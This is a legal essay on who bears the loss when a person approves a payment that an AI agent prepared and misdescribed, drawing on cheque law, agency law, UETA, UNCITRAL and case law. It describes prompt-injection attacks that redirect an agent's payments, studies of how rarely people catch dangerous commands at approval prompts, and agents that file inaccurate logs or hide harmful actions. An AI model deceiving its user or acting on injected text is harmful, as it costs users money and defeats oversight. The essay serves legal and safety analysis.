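Section 3-405 puts the loss on an employer when an employee with responsibility for cheques forges the payee's endorsement, even if the employer was not careless. According to the comment to that section, also published by the D.C. Council, the employer can choose and supervise its staff and insure against their dishonesty. In one of its examples, a clerk changes a supplier's address in the computer that controls the cheque-writing machine, receives the cheque at home and deposits it. In another, a clerk prepares a cheque and the treasurer signs it, believing the clerk's false claim that the company owes a supplier money. The company bears the loss in both examples. It would not automatically bear the loss if a janitor stole a cheque from a desk, because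 the janitor had no responsibility for cheques.

A bookkeeper who approves a payment that an AI agent prepared is in much the same position as that treasurer. The firm chose the agent and let it supply the payee's details, as the employer did with the clerk. But the wording of section 3-405 does not fit, because an agent is not a person and so cannot be an employee. The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-405* counts independent contractors as employees, which might bring in the vendor, but the vendor has forged nothing and is not working with the attacker.

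Prompt injection is closer to an example in the comment to section 3-404, in which an outside thief gets into a company's computer and makes the cheque-writing machine print a cheque. The bank that paid would normally bear the loss, but here the company does, because it had agreed that the bank could charge its account for any cheque the machine produced, authorized or not. The comment does not address how well the company had guarded the computer.

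Section 3-406 covers carelessness that helps someone forge or alter a cheque. In one example, from a comment published by the D.C. Council, the writer of a $10 cheque leaves a large gap after the figure "10" and the word "ten", and the payee types in three zeros and "thousand". If the writer was careless and the bank paid in good faith, the bank can charge the writer's account $10,000. In another example, an employer keeps blank cheques and a rubber stamp of its signature in an unlocked drawer.

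The customer's carelessness must have "substantially contributed" to the forgery or alteration, which is easier to prove than direct cause. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-406*, the bank must prove that its customer was careless. If the customer then proves that the bank was careless too, the court divides the loss by how much each side's carelessness contributed. The version in the New York State Senate's *Negligence Contributing to Alteration or Unauthorized Signature* (2014) does not divide the loss, and a bank can use it only if the bank followed reasonable commercial standards.

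Suppose someone takes the stamp from the drawer and forges a cheque for 10,000, which the firm's bank pays in good faith. Suppose also that the firm and the bank were both careless, and that the court attributes 70% of the loss to the firm and 30% to the bank.

| Who was careless | Uniform version | New York version (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Bank bears 10,000 | Bank bears 10,000 |
| The firm only | Firm bears 10,000 | Firm bears 10,000 |
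| Both | Firm bears 7,000, bank 3,000 | Bank bears 10,000 |

The bank where the forger deposits the cheque can also be careless. The comment to section 3-405 describes a bank that opens an account in the name of a well-known national company for a man who says he manages its new office. The bank asks for no proof, accepts a very large cheque, and lets him wire the money abroad. A court could make that bank pay some or all of the loss.

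### Twenty Ford Explorers

The Sixth Circuit applied similar ideas to wire payments in *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018). Beau Townsend, a dealership in Ohio, agreed to sell twenty Ford Explorers to Don Hinds, a dealership in Indiana, for $736,225.40. A hacker had broken into the email account of Beau Townsend's sales manager, Jeff Columbro. The hacker set the account to hide messages from Don Hinds and forward them to a Gmail account, then passed on only what he wanted Columbro to see.

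When Don Hinds offered to pay by cheque, the hacker replied from Columbro's email address and asked for a wire transfer because of "some tax related procedures". The hacker gave the details of a Texas account in the name of K.B. Key Logistics LLC. Don Hinds sent the money in three instalments and collected the cars. Columbro later phoned to ask when the cheque would arrive.

The trial judge found both dealerships negligent but ordered Don Hinds to pay again, because Beau Townsend had never received its money. The appeal judges reversed this decision and sent the case back for a trial on each dealership's share of the responsibility.

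There was evidence against both dealers. Don Hinds had usually paid Beau Townsend by cheque, but it did not phone to ask why the payment method had changed or why the account belonged to a logistics company in Texas. Another dealer, which received similar instructions for six Explorers, became suspicious and contacted Beau Townsend. The hacker had had access to Beau Townsend's email since as early as 3 August, and Columbro failed to notice that messages from Don Hinds were arriving from a different address. The trial judge also faulted Beau Townsend for reacting slowly once it learned of a possible break-in, but by then Don Hinds had sent its last instalment.

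The appeal judges relied on two earlier cases. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a buyer paying for twelve trucks wired $570,000 to a hacker. Neither side had been careless with its email, but the buyer bore the loss because it had previously received genuine instructions for a different account and should have checked before paying. In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), a hacker diverted a $63,000 legal settlement to an account in London. Two days earlier, the claimant's lawyer had received a fake request to send the money to a Barclays account there. He had recognized it as fake but deleted it without warning the other side, so the defendants did not have to pay again.

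*Beau Townsend* leaves unclear how the trial court should use its findings. The opinion refers to the party "in the best position to prevent the fraud", which suggests that one dealership would bear the whole loss, but it also refers to apportioning the loss by comparative fault, which could leave each with a share. The judges applied Ohio law and did not recommend the opinion for full publication, which limits its value as precedent. Businesses sometimes share such losses without waiting for a court. Justia's *American Tooling Center Inc v Travelers Casualty Surety Co* (2018) describes a buyer that was tricked into paying an impostor. The buyer then paid the real seller about half of what it owed and made payment of the other half depend on an insurance claim.

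In version A, the builder is in Beau Townsend's position. The attacker has the 10,000, the builder has done his work, and the householder may have to pay twice. She has the better case if the text that manipulated her agent came from the builder's hacked email account, particularly if he knew about the break-in and did not warn her. If it came from an unknown address, the builder did nothing to help the attacker, and she will probably have to pay him in full. If a court attributed 60% of the loss to her and 40% to him, she would owe him another 6,000 and he would lose the other 4,000.

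### An approval that came through an agent

Whether something is a warning sign depends on what the relying party could see. Lady Simler called the bank's perception of the transaction critical. On that approach, a false approval card does not warn a merchant that never saw it. The merchant sees an order, a payment and a delivery address. It should notice if the tiles are going to a town where the customer has never had anything delivered, if the order is many times larger than her usual one, or if the agent sends two versions with different details. A builder who has worked for her for years knows more. If her agent pays his last instalment twice, he knows he billed for only one.

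No settled rule determines whether the use of an AI agent is itself a warning sign. *Etridge* provides an argument for treating it as one. A bank does not need to suspect a particular husband, because the type of transaction is risky enough to justify a simple precaution. Similarly, prompt injection is a known weakness, and a merchant that accepts orders from agents could send each customer a short message before delivery. Lord Nicholls expected the principle to develop further.

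The arguments against requiring merchants to check are stronger for ordinary purchases. *Etridge* concerned guarantees, which are one-sided on their face, and Lord Nicholls said that the law imposes no general duty to check whether someone else improperly obtained the other party's agreement. A householder who buys tiles through an agent gets the tiles in return, so her purchase is more like the joint loan in *Pitt*, where Lord Browne-Wilkinson refused to make every couple pay for precautions that few of them needed. The householder also chose the agent and can restrict what it does, whereas the merchant can do neither. If the law treated every order from an agent as suspicious, merchants would have to confirm them all, and customers would lose much of the convenience of having an agent.

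An agent's involvement should therefore count only alongside something else. The clearest case is a payment that visibly brings the householder nothing, such as one that clears a stranger's account with the merchant. The New York rule of 1899 would let an unsuspecting merchant keep that money. But the merchant knows that software sent the payment and can see that the householder is paying someone else's debt, just as the bank could see that Ms Waller-Edwards was paying Mr Bishop's. It would be reasonable to expect the merchant to ask her before accepting the money.

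A merchant checking whether the householder approved a payment has to ask her without going through her agent. Under *Etridge* the bank writes to the wife directly, because a husband who misled her about the mortgage could also mislead her about the letter. Don Hinds did seek a kind of confirmation by emailing Columbro after each transfer, but each time the hacker replied that the money had arrived. A merchant that asks the householder's agent may get an equally worthless answer. A text message to a number she gave the merchant earlier, stating the amount and whose account will receive it, would give her a real chance to object.

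The small firm in the bookkeeper's version could not count on the *Etridge* rule even if courts extended it to agents. Lord Nicholls excluded commercial relationships because people in business can be expected to look after themselves. The firm would have to point to a red flag in the particular payment, or to carelessness of the kind the judges in *Beau Townsend* sent back for trial.

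## Whose act and whose false statement it is when an AI agent speaks

Even a merchant who had no reason to be suspicious can hold the householder to an order only if it counts as hers. Her agent wrote the order, and she saw only a one-line description of it. A court therefore has to decide when an agent's act counts as its user's. It also has to decide whose statement the description was, because she can claim damages for a false statement only from someone who is legally responsible for it.

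### Authority

Agency law decides when one person's act binds another, called the principal. In an example from Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a principal tells a human agent to send a document overnight, for up to $100, so that it arrives by 10 a.m., but does not name a carrier. The agent may choose one, because the law implies whatever authority the agent reasonably understands the task to need. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the limit and has to pay the extra $50. Express instructions and implied authority together make up "actual authority".

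"Apparent authority" protects a third party who reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the agent may act, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The agent's own assurance is not enough. If the householder tells a merchant that her assistant handles her orders, but privately limits the assistant to 500, a merchant who doesn't know about the limit can still enforce an order for 2,000. A principal may also ratify an unauthorized act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits.

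Software does not fit the legal definition of an agent. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, another American Law Institute summary of case law, the principal must consent to the agent acting for her and under her control, and the agent must consent to do so. A program cannot consent, owe anyone loyalty or repay the $50. The Restatement's commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

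However, the company behind a program can be an agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz also discuss, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which supplied software for screening job applicants, was the employers' agent. A householder might similarly argue that the vendor is her agent and owes her loyalty. That would matter in Riedl and Desai's example, in which a user wants an item for under $500 and the software finds it at $425 and $450. The software picks the $450 one because its vendor has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach their duty.

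### Attribution without authority

American legislatures have largely avoided the problem of consent by treating the program as a tool. Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act. Under the official comment, her acts include those of her "electronic agent", such as a computer that orders stock when supplies run low. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of it or read the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

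An order can be attributed to her under section 9 and still not bind her. Under that section, the order's effect depends on the context, including any agreement between the parties, and the comment allows for fraud, forgery and other grounds of invalidity. The arguments about void and voidable acts therefore remain available.

Prompt injection is a harder case for section 9. The comment covers disputes in which a sender blames a hacker and the other side responds with evidence from security procedures. But in a prompt injection attack, the householder's own agent places the order using her login, so those procedures may not detect anything wrong. She can argue that the attacker was operating the agent then, and the merchant can reply that she put the tool to work and that it was hers throughout. The merchant probably has the stronger argument, because under the comment the actions of a person's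 tool count as the person's own.

The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) offers legislatures a similar rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. The Model Law has force only where a state enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality". To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits and who benefited.

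Article 8, which is optional, limits the rule. The other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. Under the guide, this covers interference by third parties, so it should cover prompt injection. In the order for roof tiles, whether the merchant knew or should have known would again depend on the warning signs it could see.

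The householder might have more trouble with the part of the test that concerns her. Under the guide, information about a system's design is relevant to what its user should have expected. A vendor's warning that outsiders can manipulate the agent could therefore hurt her case, although the guide includes the caveat that users may not readily understand such information.

### Undoing an error

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo a mistake she makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent. Suppose she types 1,000 tiles instead of 100 on a merchant's automated order page, and the page gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She can undo the order if, on learning of the mistake, she promptly tells the merchant, takes reasonable steps to return the tiles, and has not used or benefited from them. The merchant cannot remove this right by contract.

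The right rarely helps someone whose own agent misled her. It applies only when the program belongs to the other party, and in version C the householder's own agent paired the builder's name with the scaffolder's account. The person must also have made the error herself, and it is doubtful whether believing a false description counts. A confirmation page normally defeats the right because it gives her a chance to correct the order. It should not do so if the merchant's page shows "100 tiles" but records 1,000, because the page hides the error from her. Even then, she could undo only the order, not the bank transfer, because UETA leaves most payment law to other statutes.

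The official comment has an example closer to a false approval. A buyer orders 100 widgets, and the buyer's own computer system changes the order to 1,000 before the seller receives it. Section 10 calls this a "change". The buyer can avoid the altered order if the parties had agreed on a security procedure to detect changes, the buyer followed it, and the seller did not but would have detected the change by doing so. A householder could use this rule if she and her merchant had agreed that both would confirm large orders by text message, and so could the bookkeeper's firm if it had a similar agreement. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies under the section, and they would usually have to show that the seller knew or had reason to know of the error.

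### Davos, with and without a lie

Sebastian Heyneman had asked his agent only for a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, but it accepted the 24,000-franc sponsorship. A human assistant with those instructions would not have had actual authority to accept it, since arranging a meeting does not normally require a five-figure commitment. To bind him, the organisers would have had to show apparent authority, based on something Heyneman himself had said or done. Under a rule like UNCITRAL's article 7, they could attribute the acceptance to him much more easily, and he would need article 8 or the law of mistake to escape it. He later paid a smaller sum, which looks like payment for attending rather than ratification of the sponsorship.

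Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, setting the goal but leaving the method to the contractor. Such a person is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Yao would consider holding the developer or deployer liable if the agent could make large commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. He would reduce the user's claim if the user had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts. This divides the loss sensibly between user and vendor, but it leaves open whether the organisers have a contract.

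If the agent had shown Heyneman the words "Accept a free invitation to a meeting in Davos" and he had clicked to approve, it would still have lacked actual authority, because nobody who obtains consent with a false description can reasonably believe that the principal wants the actual deal. But if the organisers had received his approval, their case for apparent authority would be stronger, because they could point to something he had done himself. His case against the vendor would also be stronger, because he would have relied on a false statement. On the reported facts, the real Heyneman has no such claim.

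### Whose description is it?

The rules that attribute the agent's acts to the householder govern her dealings with the other party to a contract, and UNCITRAL's guide expressly leaves claims against the provider of a system to other law. The order can therefore be hers as far as the merchant is concerned, even though the description on her screen is the vendor's statement. The vendor might argue that the agent's descriptions are also hers, so that she misled herself, but that would take the attribution rules too far.

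She could base a claim on that sentence in three ways. The elements vary a little between countries, but they are broadly these:

| Claim | What she has to prove | In version C |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | A false statement of fact, by someone who knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and who meant her to rely on it; reliance; loss | Fails unless a person at the vendor had that state of mind |
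| Negligent misrepresentation | A duty of care; an untrue or misleading statement; carelessness in making it; reasonable reliance; loss | Her best claim, if she can prove carelessness |
| Innocent misrepresentation | A false statement of fact that led her into a contract; no fault needed | Little use, because there is no contract whose cancellation would return the 10,000 |

"Pay 10,000 to your builder" implies that the instruction she is asked to approve names the builder's account, which was false in version C. This holds even if, as the vendor may object, the sentence is a proposal and not a statement of fact.

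A claim for innocent misrepresentation would not require her to show fault, but the usual remedy is to cancel the contract that the statement produced. She made no contract with the scaffolding firm, and she had subscribed to the agent long before it showed her this description. If the vendor had advertised that the agent's descriptions always match its payments, she could perhaps cancel her subscription and recover her fees. Her claim to recover the money from the scaffolding firm depends on her mistake, not on anyone's misrepresentation.

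### A promise made by a chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, supports her on negligence. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but could not get a partial refund.

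Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. As a service provider, the airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

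In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". The criticism is fair, because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers never had to decide what careful testing would look like. A better-prepared vendor would bring test results, error rates and warnings. The decision is more useful on attribution, because Moffatt did not have to show which person or program had composed the answer.

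The householder's vendor can also argue that Air Canada knew its own refund policy, whereas an agent has to describe payments using whatever it finds in a customer's inbox. This is a good answer to a claim about the roof in version B, since the vendor cannot know whether the builder finished it. It is a weaker answer in version C, because the vendor's software held both the description and the payment instruction when it displayed the card. Checking the account number against the builder's earlier invoices might have exposed the mismatch, and the householder could argue that reasonable care required that check.

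### Looking for a guilty mind

Deceit depends on what someone knew or believed, and the law does not treat software as knowing or believing anything. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs traded with no person watching, though the case concerned mistake in contract rather than deceit.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with software written mainly by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. He had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether for when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update a program that supplied most of the exchange's orders. In the disruption that followed, the exchange automatically closed out two customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at or just below the fallback price,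 about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the thirteen trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had known, or should have known, about it. A majority of the court held that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. The majority asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he did not have the necessary knowledge, so the trades stood.

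They added an example that bears on version A. If one person lies to another, who therefore accepts an offer from a third party who knew nothing of the lie and had no part in it, the deceived person's mistake does not undo the contract with the third party. In version A, the attacker is the liar, the householder is the person deceived, and the merchant with the roof tiles is the third party.

The court's method relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Boonen had chosen the figure of 10 himself, so the judges could ask him why. Nobody at the householder's vendor chose the words "Pay 10,000 to your builder" or decided to attach the scaffolder's account number. A court that questioned the programmers in version C would probably find that they knew the agent sometimes made mistakes but had never heard of this payment. Knowing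 that mistakes will happen is not enough for deceit, just as a newspaper publisher who knows that some report next month will be wrong is not lying when it appears.

The period the court chose may help her more, because the court counted anything the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the contract was made. Suppose the vendor discovered in March that its agent regularly mixed up payees, and left the approval card unchanged because a warning would put customers off. A court might well find that by June the vendor no longer cared whether its descriptions were true, which is enough for deceit.

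In *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, Coyle describes a comparable case under UK law, in which an agent chooses a subscription upgrade and presents it as what the user asked for. Coyle does not rule out fraud if the provider knowingly deployed a system that predictably favours options that earn the provider more money. She expects such cases to be rare and most errors to count as negligent or innocent misrepresentation. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind, possibly based on a system's design and the circumstances in which someone deployed it, but left the matter to judges.

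### Judging the maker by what it built

Yao's answer is to stop looking for intent in the software. The question should be whether a person or company designed, deployed or operated a system that could do the harm without meaningful review. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements:

- The system describes any high-risk action and obtains confirmation before taking it.
- It shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
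- It checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals.
- It keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

A court can find out whether a product had these features without deciding what anyone believed. California's AB 316 takes a similar approach by barring the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In version C, the vendor did ask for confirmation, but the description was false. The standard would have to require an accurate description, because otherwise a vendor could meet it with a confirmation card that gives no protection.

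If the householder relies on an objective standard, her claim becomes one for negligence. Under English law, a victim's own carelessness can reduce damages for negligence but not for deceit, and the vendor will point out that she clicked without checking the account. Yao also accepts that a user who ignores clear warnings should bear part of the loss. Risking lower damages in order to use an objective standard seems reasonable in version C, where nobody lied, but it would be a poor choice if the vendor had known for months that its descriptions were false.

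### Passing on a lie

In version A, the attacker knew that the money would not go to the builder and meant the householder to believe that it would. He used her agent as he might have used a forged letter, and it should not matter that the software chose the final wording. He is liable in deceit, though she would have to find him to recover anything. The vendor did not intend to deceive her, so her claim against it is for negligence in letting a stranger's text determine what the approval card displayed.

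When an agent passes on someone else's lie, the vendor's legal position depends partly on how the card words it. In version B, a card reading "Your builder writes that the roof is finished" would be true, because he did write that. A card reading "Roof finished" would turn his claim into an assertion by the vendor's product. But the householder might still struggle to show that she reasonably relied on a software company to tell her the condition of her roof.

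In version C the false description came from the vendor's own product, so no outsider is to blame for it. She may need the vendor's records to show that her case is version C and not version A. Yao would let a court draw an inference against a company that controlled the records and failed to keep them. Rivers did something similar in *Moffatt* when he accepted the passenger's figure for what the bereavement fare would have been, because Air Canada was best placed to prove the fare and offered no evidence.

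## How well people check what they approve

Whatever the householder claims, the vendor and the bank can reply that she clicked "approve" and should have checked first. A careless signer loses under *Saunders*, negligent misrepresentation requires reasonable reliance, and some refund schemes give nothing back to a grossly negligent customer. Judges applying such tests have mostly had to guess how carefully people read approval screens. Vendors and researchers have recently begun to measure this, mainly among programmers.

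### What approval rates show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many users click by reflex.

An approval rate alone shows very little about how carefully someone checks requests. If 30 requests in every 1,000 deserve a refusal, a person who judges every request correctly approves 97% of them, and so does someone who refuses 30 at random. A high rate also doesn't have to come from boredom. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI reviewer at OpenAI, which cannot get bored, approved about 99% of the requests it received.

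Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are able to say no, though they may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. A request to run one routine command, by contrast, gives them little to disagree with.

The 97% also leaves out people who have stopped seeing prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that they supervise differently, not less. That may be right for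 programming, where a user can often stop the agent halfway and undo its work, but interrupting is much less useful after a bank has sent a payment.

Of the 107 software practitioners who answered survey questions about permissions for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. People were more careful when more was at stake. Only 21% often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for internet access and connected tools. Neither survey used a representative sample, and people may not accurately describe how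 carefully they check.

### Experiments with a known right answer

Researchers can measure how carefully people check what they approve by planting something they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

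The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They had no project or money of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a householder sending 10,000. Anthropic also published the result while promoting the automated check as a replacement for prompts. But the sample is large, and these problems are unlikely to fully explain a figure as low as 13.6%.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 US residents who were more like the householder because they did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described its action accurately, including any amount of money.

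One group of 34 people approved or refused each action. Another group of 35 first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, then decided the cases their rules sent back to them.

| Unrequested action | Approved by people who decided everything | Approved by people who had set rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
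| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

Not every approval was a mistake, since many people would welcome a call to the airport and the money was not real. The second group's higher figures are hard to interpret because people who had chosen "never" for a type of action did not see prompts for it, and because Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment. Still, about a third of the first group let the assistant read private messages it had not been told to read, although the prompt described exactly that.

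### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation is the tendency to respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when it affects users of AI agents. In the company's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one such command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over a session.

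*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 400 programmers over time, across 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents' code had improved, in which case checking it less might have been sensible.

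People were approving things without checking them long before AI agents existed. Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visits to online software shops and found that one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. These studies concern phone apps and contract terms, so they are only indirect evidence about payments.

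Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations instead of looking for evidence independently. The EU AI Act names it in its human oversight duty. Unlike a habituated user, who barely reads the card, a user with automation bias may read every word and believe it because the agent has always been right. A householder whose agent has paid her bills correctly for a year is at risk of both.

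Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults passed the automatic checks, which the instructions had said covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57% of these faults and beginners caught 17%, but experience with agents did not help.

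A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

These results should make a court cautious about a witness who says she checked thoroughly, because she may be sincere and still have missed what was in front of her.

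### Usual care and reasonable care

Negligence law requires reasonable care, which may be more care than people usually take. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for not having working radios, although tugs did not yet generally carry them. A bank could similarly argue that clicking without reading is careless even if most people do it.

The studies help the householder more when the question is gross negligence. It is hard to call her conduct far below the expected standard if 86% of paid testers also approved a clearly dangerous command. The studies may also help her against the vendor, because a company that has published such figures can hardly say it expected users to catch everything.

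Warning a user about prompt injection may weaken her legal position without making her more careful. The vendor will say that the warning gave her particular reason to check. But among the developers Wu and colleagues studied, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, two factors that might lead people both to hear of more problems and to review less closely.

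### What looking harder would have shown

In Anthropic's and Yan's experiments, the text on the screen was accurate, and people who missed the problem could have found it by reading. In versions A and C, the householder's card was false, and nothing on it showed this. The experiments measure how often people miss a problem that is accurately described, so they cannot show how often people would detect a false description.

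Suppose she approved version A in half a second while watching television. She was careless, but she would have lost the money however carefully she read the card. In a negligence claim, her carelessness should reduce her damages only if it contributed to the loss. The bank therefore has to identify another check that a reasonable person would have made.

Some approval screens show accurate information that few people can use, such as an unfamiliar account number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. One prompt asked the user to approve a short, ordinary-looking command that ran a script, but did not show what the script would do. Because the paper examined only reports of failures, its figures do not show how common such prompts are.

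In Version D, the account details are on a further screen, and she would have recognised the error if she had looked. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) gives some idea of how often people look. Twenty-two participants used websites that contained design tricks, sometimes working alone and sometimes watching a recording of an agent, which they could stop. Supervising an agent often made them more cautious. For example, 80% of supervisors avoided a harmful pre-selected setting, compared with 33% of people working alone. When a site disguised relevant information or made it look unimportant, only 33% of supervisors found it and acted on it, compared with 20% of people working alone. The percentages are rough, because the study had only 22 people and one website for each trick, but they suggest that a vendor who puts the account number behind a link should expect most customers not to see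 it.

### Checking the agent against itself

The approver might have asked the agent whether the account was really her builder's, or read its log of what it had done. Neither check would have helped much. If planted text had led the agent to treat the attacker's account as the builder's, its answer and its log would probably both contain that mistake. Because both come from the agent, agreement between them would not show that the account was the right one.

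*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who believed an agent's inaccurate log of a pizza order. The log listed three items added to the cart, but the cart, which was open in the browser, contained two. In a later study with 12 participants, the researchers tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The researchers say that describing an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability".

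The person approving an agent's actions also can't assume that an action is harmless because the agent says nothing about it. In *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary computer screens, agents often completed a harmful action without telling the user about it.

A useful check must rely on a source the agent cannot write to. The approver could speak to the builder by phone, or get the account holder's name directly from the bank's records. An old invoice is good evidence only if she opens it herself instead of asking the agent to read it to her.

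### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person, who had little control over what went wrong, protects the system and the companies behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated that it was closed, because the light tracked the command to close the valve, not the valve's actual position. Much of the blame fell on the operators. An approval card can mislead in the same way if it shows the agent's mistaken description of a payment while the bank receives a different account number.

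The usual reply is that the householder, unlike an employee at somebody else's control panel, chose to delegate, saved time by it, and could have paid the builder herself. If everyone who lacks full control escapes responsibility, there may be nobody left to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses it in relation to crimes that AI agents might arrange by hiring people. Krook would make users strictly liable for commonly known risks and hold developers liable too. Making users answerable is easier to accept for a lost payment than for a crime, since a person can bear part of a loss without anyone calling her a wrongdoer.

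The reply is persuasive for the risks she controls. She decides whether the agent may access her bank account and whether to give it a standing permission. If she allowed unlimited payments to anyone, it seems fair for her to bear some of the loss. But choosing to use an agent gave her no control over the words on the card. The vendor had some control over them, and it also profits from her use of the agent.

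When the approver is the small firm's bookkeeper, the two arguments apply to different people. The firm chose the agent and gains from the time it saves, so it can fairly carry some of the risk. The bookkeeper may have had no say in the choice and gets none of the profit. If the firm dismisses her for approving a description she could not check, she is in the position Elish describes.

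## Payments approved under deception

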